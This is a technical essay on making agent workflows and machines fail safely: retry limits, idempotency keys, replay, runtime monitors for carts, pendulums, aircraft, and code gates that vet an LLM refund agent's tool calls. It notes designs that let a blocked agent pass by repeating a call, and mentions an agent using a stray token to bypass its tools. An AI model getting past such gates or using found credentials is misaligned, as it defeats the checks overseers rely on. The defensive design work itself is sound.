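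Each programmer chose a modest limit of three, but the limits multiply across layers. The same happens to all the shop's other jobs during an outage, when the provider can least handle extra traffic. The builder can switch off retries in all layers but one, or pass a single count of remaining attempts down through them. Adding a random amount to each wait also stops hundreds of jobs from retrying at the same instant.

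### Why retrying a model is different

A language-model agent that is retried after a temporary fault may send a different request, whereas ordinary code normally sends the same one. For example, an agent handling a customer's email about a jacket may request a $40 refund on its first attempt and an exchange on its second. If the refund has already gone through, the customer gets both. Before retrying an agent, code therefore has to check what kind of failure occurred and whether the first attempt took effect.

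| Failure | Did anything take effect? | What the code should do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider refuses a call because of its rate limit | No | Wait, then send the same call |
| The model's output fails a format check | No | Ask again and include the error message |
| The worker dies during a model call | No, though the shop may pay for the tokens | Run the call again when the lease expires |
| The payment service reports a closed account | No | Stop and pass the job to a person |
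| A payment request times out | Unknown | Establish what happened, or repeat the request in a form that cannot pay twice |

The failure most specific to models is a wrong answer. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) pairs every model step with a guard, an exit check much like StateM's. If the guard rejects an output, the guard's error message goes into the next prompt. Once an output passes, the workflow moves on and clears those messages.

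Suppose each attempt passes with probability at least ε, whatever happened before. The chance that R attempts all fail is then at most (1 − ε)^R. For a workflow of K steps to succeed with probability δ, each step needs

R ≥ ln(1 − δ^(1/K)) / ln(1 − ε)

attempts. With four steps that each pass 70% of the time, the builder needs five attempts per step to reach 99%.

Thompson tested 13 small models on three programming tasks, with 50 trials for each combination and a retry limit of three. The largest gain was on a password checker, where the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 went from 0% to 66%. The error messages must have helped, because blind repetition could hardly have produced such a gain. Across the experiments, models that could follow the instructions used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation as a single attempt.

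Some of the other results contradict the formula. Granite-Code, with 8 billion parameters, solved a text-template task in 50% of single attempts. The formula predicts 87.5% for three independent attempts, but the model reached only 76% with the guard. Phi4-Mini fell from 60% to 58% on a caching task, where the formula predicts at least 94%. Thompson calls the formula conservative because feedback should make each new attempt more likely to succeed. He suggests that Phi4-Mini may have overreacted to the feedback. For these two models, a failed attempt in the prompt seems to have made the next one worse. A builder should measure how often second attempts succeed instead of calculating it from first attempts.

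In a further experiment, the models first wrote the tests and then a program that had to pass them. On the password checker, the best model succeeded in 14% of trials, and it often failed because its own tests were wrong. More retries would not have fixed those failures, since a correct program would also have failed the tests. The tests therefore have to come from a source other than the model being checked.

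### When retrying does not help

Thompson's workflow ends in failure when a step has used up its retries. A builder may want the system to try something else first.

In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, Wei (2026) describes the agent loop, in which the model picks each next step, as a scheduler that never has more than one piece of work ready and selects work by a rule nobody can inspect. A survey of 70 open-source agent projects found that 42 used such a loop. The loop itself does not limit how often the model may retry, and when the model changes its plan, it leaves no reliable record of the old one.

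Wei's proposed alternative, Graph Harness, represents the plan as a graph of steps and dependencies. A step becomes ready when every step it depends on has finished, and code can run all the ready steps at once. For a refund, reading the order record and judging the photo could run together, while calculating the amount would wait for both. The plan stays fixed until code issues a new numbered version. When a step fails, the system must first retry it, then patch that part of the plan, and only then make a new plan. Each stage has a limit, so recovery has to end.

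Graph Harness is a design without an implementation or experiments. In Wei's example, a bug fix takes 11 turns in a loop and six rounds in the graph, but the comparison assumes a perfect plan. The graph also tries two alternative patches at once, which Wei's rules exclude elsewhere. In the survey, Wei often saw failure loops in graph-based projects but rarely in those built as state machines, where code lists the allowed states and moves, so the limits on recovery may matter more than the graph.

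Recovery also needs a state to return to. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a conceptual paper, argues that a resumed agent needs its earlier context and memory as well as the saved data. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) instead recommends restarting from the last accepted checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state, and discarding the conversation because it may be confused or contaminated. The new attempt gets evidence of the error and a narrower task, and after a set number of restarts within a set time, the problem goes to someone else. Either approach can be right, depending on the failure. The next worker should have the conversation if the previous one merely lost power, but if the model has misunderstood the customer, the same conversation will probably mislead it again.

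Wang and colleagues estimated how often restoring an agent to an earlier state would rescue a failed run. They had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems in full and locate the earliest error in each. Restoring the agent's own state to just before that error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The figure of 35 may be too high, because the starting point of an error isn't known during a run. The typical error entered about 18% of the way through a run and surfaced much later, so the newest checkpoint would usually contain it. The researchers did not actually restore any runs, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 records.

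The way a system stores its state also affects how many tokens a retry uses. Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, measured 904 tokens per retry when a single agent did all the work. Splitting the work into fixed stages raised this to 1,632, because a retry had to reread what earlier stages had produced. When the stages exchanged structured data in an agreed format, a retry used 436 tokens.

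### A crash after payment

Suppose a shop owes a customer a $40 refund. Worker A sends the refund request, and the payment service transfers the money. Worker A's computer loses power before the confirmation arrives, so the shop's record shows no payment. Half a minute later, worker A's lease on the job expires, and worker B takes the job.

If worker B starts again from the email, it will probably pay another $40. An idempotent request prevents this because it has the same effect whether the service receives it once or several times. The sender attaches an idempotency key, a unique label for the intended action, and the payment service stores each key with its result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without paying again. It should reject a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

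The key has to come from the job, not the model's wording. Wang and colleagues point out that a model generates its request afresh each time, so a key calculated from the text of the first version may not match the second. They also cite earlier work showing that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat payments they already made. A key such as "claim 5107, refund" stays the same however the model phrases the request. *Agents Need Transaction Boundaries, Not Bigger Prompts* (2026), a blog post, recommends that each such call also carry a step identifier, the condition the agent believes to be true and a test of success that code can run. For the jacket, the condition might be that the claim has no earlier refund, and the test might be that the payment record shows exactly one $40 refund.

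Worker B also needs worker A's decisions. Durable execution provides them by saving the result of each step as it finishes. Worker B runs the workflow program from the beginning, but when it reaches a step with a saved result, it uses that result instead of running the step again. This is called replay.

1. Worker B finds the model's saved reading of the email, so it does not call the model again.
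2. It finds the saved amount of $40, along with the request and key that worker A stored before contacting the payment service.
3. It finds no result for the payment, so it sends the same request with the same key.
4. The payment service recognises the key and returns the original confirmation.
5. Worker B saves the confirmation, sends the reply to the customer and marks the job as completed.

Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic. If the code reads the clock or draws a random number, it has to save that value too. A job that started under one version of the code should finish under the same version. The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the workflow saves each of its answers.

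The key is still needed even when results are saved. The payment and the shop's record are in separate systems, so a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other is. If Worker A had marked the refund as paid before sending the request, a crash between those two steps would have left the customer without the money.

If a payment service doesn't accept keys, worker B has to check whether the refund exists. Even if it finds none, the first request may still be on its way. *Bounded Autonomy* forbids repeating an action while its outcome is unknown, so the job should wait for the service's settled records or go to a person.

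The saved record must survive any failure that destroys the worker. According to AI Engineer's *harness engineering*, Anthropic's Managed Agents keep each session's event log outside the process that runs the agent. The record must also be complete. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes a prototype that retries temporary failures up to three times, with growing waits, and stops orphaned jobs before they reach the model. But if its queue loses its data, the function that rebuilds a job from the database does not yet restore every field the model's workers need. Old records eventually have to be deleted, and guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests an expiry time for workflows that never finish. The refund agent's expiry time has to be longer than a colleague might take to approve a payment.

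### Compensation and dead letters

A job can fail after some of its steps have succeeded. Suppose a shop has refunded a customer $40 for a jacket and now tries to cancel the replacement, but the parcel has already left. Code can't undo the refund as it would a change in its own database. It can only compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one, such as charging the customer $40 again. The bank may decline the charge, and the customer may reasonably object.

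Putting the steps in a good order is therefore better than relying on compensation. The workflow should cancel the parcel first, which is easy to reverse, then pay, and send the email last. If the cancellation fails, the shop hasn't paid anything yet. A compensating action also needs its own idempotency key, since a worker can crash partway through it.

A job that has used up its attempts goes to a dead-letter queue, which holds failed jobs for a person to examine. The scheduler should count an attempt when it grants the lease, because a crashed worker reports nothing. Otherwise, an email that crashes every worker that opens it, perhaps because of a damaged attachment, could be retried indefinitely.

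Someone has to be responsible for this queue and get an alert when it grows or its oldest job passes a certain age, because the customers whose jobs are in it are still waiting. Each entry should include the saved results, the errors and any payment whose outcome is unknown. When a colleague repairs a job and sends it back, the job keeps its old idempotency key so that a refund from three days ago doesn't go out twice.

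## Limiting the actions of a physical machine

A moving cart can't wait in a queue for a person to handle it, as a failed refund job can. A limit on its actions has to take effect while the backup controller can still take over successfully, so the builder has to work out how early to apply the limit.

### How fast the cart may go

The cart's backup controller only brakes, so the edge of its recoverable region is a stopping distance. Let v be the speed, t the time before the cart begins to slow, a the braking and d the clear distance ahead. The cart can stop in time if

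v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for speed gives

v ≤ a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

For an obstacle that only the planner can recognise, t is 0.155 s. With braking of 2 m/s² and 1 m of clear space ahead, the cart may travel at up to about 1.7 m/s. It needs 1.31 m of clear space to travel at its top speed of 2 m/s. The table also gives limits for a wet floor, assuming that water halves the braking.

| Clear distance | Highest speed, dry floor | Highest speed, wet floor |
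|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.74 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.14 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.71 m/s | 1.27 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s (top speed) | 1.85 m/s |

If the monitor applies the dry-floor limit on a wet floor, a cart with 1 m of clear floor ahead is still moving at about 1.2 m/s when it hits the shelf. If the monitor always applies the wet-floor limit, the cart is about a quarter slower than necessary at that distance when the floor is dry.

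The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant until the brakes act. A cart that starts at 1.71 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² for the whole 0.155 s needs 1.15 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 1 m away. Testing the present state is therefore not enough. The monitor has to use Sha's test, which checks the state that a command would lead to.

The region depends on both the machine and the backup controller, so better brakes would enlarge it. The backup controller must also be able to keep the machine in the region indefinitely. A stopped cart stays where it is, but an aeroplane's backup has to end in a manoeuvre the aeroplane can continue, such as flying in a circle. For a spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe orbit.

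Most machines have too many variables for a formula like the cart's. An engineer can calculate the region in advance and store it, which makes the run-time check fast. But the stored region is usually smaller than the true one, and for complicated machines the calculation may be impossible. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state while the machine is running. A simulation can account for new obstacles or a changed load, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

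### Ways to correct a command

Clamping is the simplest correction. Code replaces any speed above the limit with the limit itself, so a request for 2 m/s with 1 m clear becomes 1.71 m/s. This works well when the limit concerns a single number, but it can fail when several numbers matter together. For example, if the planner steers sharply to avoid a box and the code clamps only the turning rate, the cart may turn too little and hit the box.

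Shielding, or masking, suits a planner that chooses from a list. Suppose the cart's options are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s. With 1 m clear, code removes 2 m/s before the planner chooses, so the planner can pick the best remaining option. At least one acceptable option must always remain, so the list must include braking and the shield must act early enough for braking to work.

Engineers often use shields during reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. They can instead penalize dangerous actions through the reward, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not guarantee safety once the machine is in use. Hobbs and colleagues also say that how best to include a shield in training is an open question. One concern is that the controller may come to rely on the shield.

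A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. The engineer defines a number, h, that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the condition on every command is

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Of all the commands that meet this condition, the code sends the one closest to what the planner requested.

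For the cart, leaving out the reaction time, h = 2ad − v². This is zero when the cart can only just stop. If the command is an acceleration, u, then d shrinks at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −2v(a + u). The condition becomes

u ≤ γ(2ad − v²)/(2v) − a

Suppose the cart is moving at 1 m/s and the planner requests an acceleration of 1 m/s². The table shows the acceleration that reaches the motors at different distances from an obstacle. Negative numbers mean braking. The last column shows a system that makes no correction until the cart reaches the edge of the region.

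| Clear distance | Barrier function, γ = 1 per second | Barrier function, γ = 4 per second | Switching at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 1 m | −0.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | −1.5 m/s² | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 0.3 m | −1.9 m/s² | −1.6 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

With the lower γ, the cart starts braking gently at 1 m, although it could stop in a quarter of that distance. The higher γ lets the planner do more but makes the eventual braking more sudden. The higher value suits a cart with a light, stable load, while a cart carrying a tall stack of boxes may need the lower one.

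Choosing h is the difficult part. The clear distance alone would not work, because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration, so the condition would not constrain the command. Machines with several motors also need a small optimisation in every control cycle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn that this optimisation may have no solution when limits conflict or the motors are too weak. For some machines, it is also hard to put an upper bound on how long the optimisation takes. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a backup controller for when the optimisation fails.

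Simplex (the last column of the table) passes on the planner's command unchanged until the next step would take the machine outside the region, then gives the backup controller full control. It suits machines with a simple, dependable backup, but the change can be abrupt. On the cart, the acceleration goes from 1 to −2 m/s² in a single step.

The monitor can also switch controllers very rapidly, which engineers call chatter. If it returned control as soon as the cart was back inside the region, the cart might brake for 5 ms, accelerate for 5 ms and repeat this cycle up to 100 times a second. This wears out the motors and brakes. One remedy is hysteresis, in which the backup controller keeps control until the machine is well inside the region. Another is latching, in which it keeps control until a specified event, such as a complete stop or a reset by a person.

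Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions avoid chatter because the correction changes smoothly. Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the weaknesses of barrier functions, because small fluctuations near the edge can switch the correction on and off. Both may be right, since a correction that is smooth in a mathematical model can still switch on and off when the sensor readings are noisy. A builder can check for chatter by running the filter on recorded sensor data.

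Blending the two controllers' commands to smooth the change, with more weight on the backup near the edge, can cause a collision. If the planner steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, an equal mixture sends the machine straight into it. Jäger and colleagues add that blended control is hard to prove safe, and that a builder may have to bring in the backup earlier than necessary to get a proof.

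All these limits add parts that can fail and need testing. Hobbs and colleagues advise using a simple controller alone if it can do the whole job.

### Checking the backup plan at run time

Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance. Braking is easy to verify, but a group of aircraft on crossing paths may have no simple manoeuvre that always works. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need for advance verification by checking each of the backup controller's plans before relying on it.

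1. The learned planner proposes the next command, for example 1.5 m/s for the next 40 ms.
2. The backup controller, which may also be a neural network, adds the commands that would follow, such as braking until the cart stands still.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If every state is acceptable and the last one is safe indefinitely, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command.
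4. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The machine starts with a safe sequence, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe sequence. If the module finds no replacement, the rest of the old sequence is still safe. Both controllers can therefore produce bad commands, or none at all, without causing a collision. This proof of safety holds only if the decision module is correct and its model of the machine is accurate.

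A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the cart would never go anywhere. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, called transparency. The learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence. Real backup controllers and decision modules won't always meet the last two conditions, so some interventions will be unnecessary.

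The method worked well in simulation. In one test, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but all the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

The other tests used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller came from neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues applied them to larger groups. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, below the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the run-time check and a limit of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet.

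The check also made the protection less intrusive. In a test with four aircraft, the networks alone sent them on long detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With the check, they flew more directly and came within 1,600 feet of each other, which was still allowed. A group of 15 aircraft crossed the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

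That last result is only six inches above the limit, although the limit is three times the near-collision distance. The simulated aircraft followed the same equations that the module used for its predictions, so the tests don't show what happens when a real aircraft behaves differently. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also calculated the full range of positions that sensor errors or small disturbances could produce. This took only about 2 ms, but the range widened with every step into the future. Allowing for it would make the module reject more plans.

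The check may also take too long for large groups. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another would run at less than four times real time, so the module could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, while crossing the circle took nearly two minutes. A real system for 15 aircraft would probably need much faster or parallel computation.

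### The Pisa pendulum and rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in Pisa built the older form of Simplex on real machines, with the learned controller and the protection on the same chip. Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm. This doesn't require a neural network, but it is a demanding test of timing because the pole falls quickly.

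A hypervisor divided the chip into two isolated domains. The untrusted domain ran Linux and the neural network on three processor cores with 2 GB of memory. The trusted domain ran a small real-time operating system on one core with 256 MB. It contained the safety monitor, the backup controller and all the code that read the sensors and drove the motor. The network could therefore affect the motor only by writing a number to a buffer, and the trusted domain could ignore that number.

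The monitor ran every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. In each control cycle, the trusted domain measured the angles of the arm and the pole and sent the state to Linux. The network calculated a motor command and wrote it to the buffer. The control task then sent the motor either this command or the backup controller's, depending on the monitor's decision. The monitor also checked whether the buffer contained a fresh command, so a late command could trigger the switch to the backup controller.

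The monitor calculated xᵀPx to decide whether the pendulum was recoverable. x is a list of four numbers: how far the arm and the pole are from balance, and how fast each is moving. P is a fixed table of weights. The result is zero at perfect balance and grows as the pendulum moves away from it. The researchers chose P so that all states with a value below 1 formed the largest ellipsoid they could fit inside the region from which the backup controller recovers.

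When the value reached 1, the monitor switched to the backup controller. It returned control to the network only after the value fell below 0.1, a threshold Nesti and colleagues chose by experiment. With a single threshold, the network could have pushed the pendulum straight back to it, and the two controllers would have alternated rapidly.

The network had 769 parameters and was trained in a simulator that included random pushes. In the experiment, its response to a stronger external push drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup controller, which brought the pendulum back near balance, and the network then resumed control.

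Over 10,000 samples, the round trip from the trusted domain to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. Every sample finished within the 4 ms period, but the slowest did so by only 0.024 ms. By the 3/n bound, the true rate of late commands could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about one every 13 seconds at 250 cycles a second. The isolation allowed the protection to run without waiting for the network. Calculating xᵀPx took less than 0.0004 ms, and choosing between the controllers took at most 0.0031 ms.

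The monitor tested only the current state, so it could in principle miss a bad command that would take the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state in a single step. Nesti and colleagues write that a guarantee requires predicting the next state and testing that instead. They left the prediction out because time and computing resources were limited, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The experiment therefore shows that the switch works but doesn't establish the theoretical guarantee.

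They also checked whether errors in their model could have made the ellipsoid too large. They varied the model's physical parameters by 5% and simulated the backup controller from many states on the ellipsoid's surface. The controller recovered every time, though they acknowledge that a finite sample can't rule out a failure between the points they tested.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide, with two turns. The researchers had no convenient formula for its recoverable region, so they used three zones based on distance to an obstacle. As the rover approached, the code first limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor.

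The monitor used only the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, so it did not depend on a neural network to recognise obstacles. The scanner took ten readings a second, which set the rover's control period at 100 ms. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, the rover travelled about 30 cm between readings.

The front zones worked in the reported tests. When commanded to drive at a wall at nearly top speed, the rover stopped before hitting it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within 100 ms. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed output, raising its maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, but the zones repeatedly reduced its speed, and the rover reached the end without a collision or a full stop.

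The side zones were less conservative. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a narrow corridor. They argued that small zones were enough because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. But this relies on the untrusted component behaving normally, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. One successful run at 2 m/s is weak evidence that the side zones would be adequate during a real attack. Clamping the speed to 1 m/s in the trusted domain would have removed the dependence on the untrusted component.

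### A second backup controller and a real floor

A monitor with one backup controller has to intervene whenever that controller might fail, even if another could still recover. Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce these early interventions by giving a delivery robot two backup controllers. Both followed the planned path, one at 1 m/s and the other at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower one could recover from more situations, but the faster one usually returned to the path sooner. The robot had to stay within 1 m of the path, as it would on a pavement.

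The researchers did most of the calculation in advance. For each controller and each range of path curvature, they calculated the positions and headings from which that controller could recover without breaking the 1 m limit. This took about 100 minutes per controller. During operation, the monitor estimated the curvature of the path ahead and looked up the positions and headings that were safe for all the curvatures the robot might meet. The main controller stayed in control as long as at least one backup controller could recover from the predicted state.

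In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation, predicting one control period of 50 ms was enough. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never went more than 0.982 m from the path. Adding the second backup let the robot go only slightly farther from the path before the monitor intervened, an average of 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 m with the slower backup alone and 0.39 m with the faster one alone.

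The real robot behaved very differently. The table shows its largest distance from the path on circular tracks of three curvatures, again with reversed steering. The second column gives results for each backup tested separately on one of the circles, in a more realistic simulator with slipping wheels.

| Prediction | Simulator with slipping wheels | Real robot, slower backup | Real robot, faster backup | Real robot, both |
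|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With one-step prediction, the robot strayed more than 11 m from its path, although the calculation allowed only 1 m. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and the time the robot needs to change speed. Ten-step prediction looked sufficient in the simulator and with either backup alone, but with both backups combined, the real robot still exceeded the limit three times. Only 15-step prediction kept it within the limit in every configuration.

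The proof was valid for the equations, but the safety of the real robot depended on a margin that the researchers found by trial. The Pisa pendulum used even less prediction and stayed upright, probably because its ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. Both machines needed a margin for the difference between the model and reality. A builder can provide this margin through a smaller region, a longer prediction or a lower assumed braking rate, but has to test the real machine to confirm that the margin is large enough.

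The longer prediction makes the monitor intervene earlier. With 15 steps, the real robot never used the last 32 cm of the metre it was allowed. The second backup controller was supposed to give the main controller more freedom, but in simulation it added only 3 to 5 cm. It also caused the three violations at ten steps, so a single backup might have been better for this robot.

In a final test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. It drove an outdoor route three times with a prediction of 12 steps. The largest distance from the path was 0.41 m, and the longest intervention lasted 1.05 s, not counting activations at the start and end of the route. The paper doesn't report a run without the protection, so it isn't clear whether the network would have broken the limit on its own.

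The monitor was fast enough for this robot, which has a control period of 50 ms. Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, it took 0.028 ms per decision on average and 4.13 ms at most. Jäger and colleagues have not explained the large gap between the average and the maximum. The warehouse cart runs its monitor every 5 ms, and its cheaper version needs the same processor for the control task, so a check that occasionally takes 4.13 ms would be unsuitable for the cart.

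### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Aircraft have the longest service record with such a limit. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, has been in use on the F-16 since 2014. It is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the main controller. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer, and takes over when the path touches the buffer. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

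The F-16 always uses this manoeuvre, even when another would be more efficient. Engineers could verify it in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues report that recognising it from training helped pilots trust the system.

The designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and, unexpectedly, "prevent collisions" third. To avoid doing harm, the system must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or after a part it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation sensor, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, the system must not activate during landing, and the pilot can switch it off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying.

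False alarms were a serious concern because pilots might switch the system off and lose its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do this. The designers therefore needed to know how long the system could wait before pulling up and still be useful. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their anxiety.

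The designers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds from these flights. An intervention does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds meant a drop of at least 1,350 feet.

The manufacturer's Israeli chief executive says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports. Taiwan plans to fit it to all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Public pressure for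 the upgrade grew there after an F-16V disappeared during a training flight in January. The air force has said that a computer failure may have caused that crash. If so, the system might not have prevented it, because it relies on the aircraft's computers.

The count of lives saved comes from a company that sells the system, and it leaves out false activations and collisions the system failed to prevent. Still, pilots have kept the system switched on often enough for it to save aircraft, which supports the designers' decision to rank avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing collisions. The record is weaker evidence of how often a learned controller would trigger such a limit. A trained pilot seldom flies close enough to the ground to need rescuing, but a neural network that has learned to take the shortest path may drive the cart to the edge of its recoverable region in every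 aisle.

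## Limiting the actions of a software agent

The refund agent, unlike the cart, needs no stopping distance, because nothing in the shop changes until ordinary code runs a tool call. The backup action is to refuse the call, which leaves the records unchanged, but the hard part is knowing which calls to refuse.

### What a gate needs

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

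g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate reads the database but never writes to it, and it is deterministic because it doesn't call a model. When it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result and can try something else.

Putting a rule in the prompt is less predictable than enforcing it in code. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026) tested two commercial models on drafting response plans for 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organisation. Adding the policy to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break it much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. Code that checked the finished plans removed 466 actions that lacked a required approval, without reducing how many of the human analysts' own steps the plans covered.

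Every call has to pass through the gate, as with Anderson's reference monitor. Security engineers call this complete mediation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial gate that checks every request an agent sends through Amazon's gateway, but it doesn't check requests that take another route. If the refund agent could run programs and find the payment service's password in a file, it could pay customers without using the refund tool, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had come across. The gate should therefore hold the password, and the agent should be able to reach the payment service only through the gate.

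The check also belongs at the tool call. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of enforcing the same verification step. The rate of unauthorised changes was 4.4% when code tracked the phase of the conversation, and zero when code refused any change requested before verification. Task success rose from 20% with phase tracking to 49% with refusal, although the phase-tracking design also restricted the agent in other ways. The average cost rose from 1.6 to 2.2 cents.

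Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent therefore has no tool for deleting records, so a mistake in the gate's rules can't cause a deletion.

The gate's facts have to come from sources the model cannot alter. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates that take facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a model's statement that the customer has agreed does not count as agreement. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies a similar rule to identifiers in a car assistant. The assistant can navigate to a place only if an earlier tool result contained that place's identifier, so the model cannot use one it invented.

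Although a customer's message is good evidence of what the customer wants, it is an unreliable source for facts such as when a parcel arrived. In one of Reddy and colleagues' test cases, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled the case correctly in all 16 runs because the gate read the booking record. No setup without gates succeeded more than once in 16 runs.

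### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a gate can't reach a decision, for example because the order database doesn't respond. A gate that fails open allows the call, and one that fails closed refuses it.

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, meaning that if a gate crashes, the software logs the error and runs the call anyway, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a shop, anyone who found an order number that crashed the gate could get around the limit. The refund gate therefore fails closed, and the claim waits in the queue until the database recovers. Failing open would be fine for a search of the shop's public catalogue.

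The wording of a rule can also determine what happens when information is missing. "Refuse a refund if the order arrived more than 30 days ago" and "allow a refund only if the order arrived within the last 30 days" give the same result when the delivery date is on file. If the date is missing, the first rule allows the refund and the second blocks it. Yu and colleagues' system favors the second form for approvals and permissions. Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses, denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it.

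Some published designs are not hard limits, because an agent can get past them after being blocked. *AgentLTL*, a system Elkoussy and Perez (2026) built to check the order of tool calls, has a mode that blocks a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), lets an agent revise a rejected change twice, then carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. These designs may still help an agent correct its mistakes.

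### Building the refund gate

Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund for a jacket. The gate makes six checks:

1. **Identity.** The customer signs in through a link, and the login session supplies the account number. The model can't supply or change it. An email's sender address would not be enough because it is easy to forge.
2. **Ownership.** The gate looks up the order and confirms that it belongs to that account.
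3. **Date.** It confirms from the delivery record that the parcel arrived within the last 30 days.
4. **Amount.** The refund must be more than zero and no more than the price paid minus earlier refunds on the order. Other code has already calculated the amount, but the gate checks it again in case that code has a bug.
5. **Customer total.** The gate adds up the customer's automatic refunds over the last 30 days, including any still in progress. With this one, they may not exceed $100.
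6. **Approval.** A refund above $50, or one that would exceed the customer total, needs a colleague's recorded approval for that order and amount.

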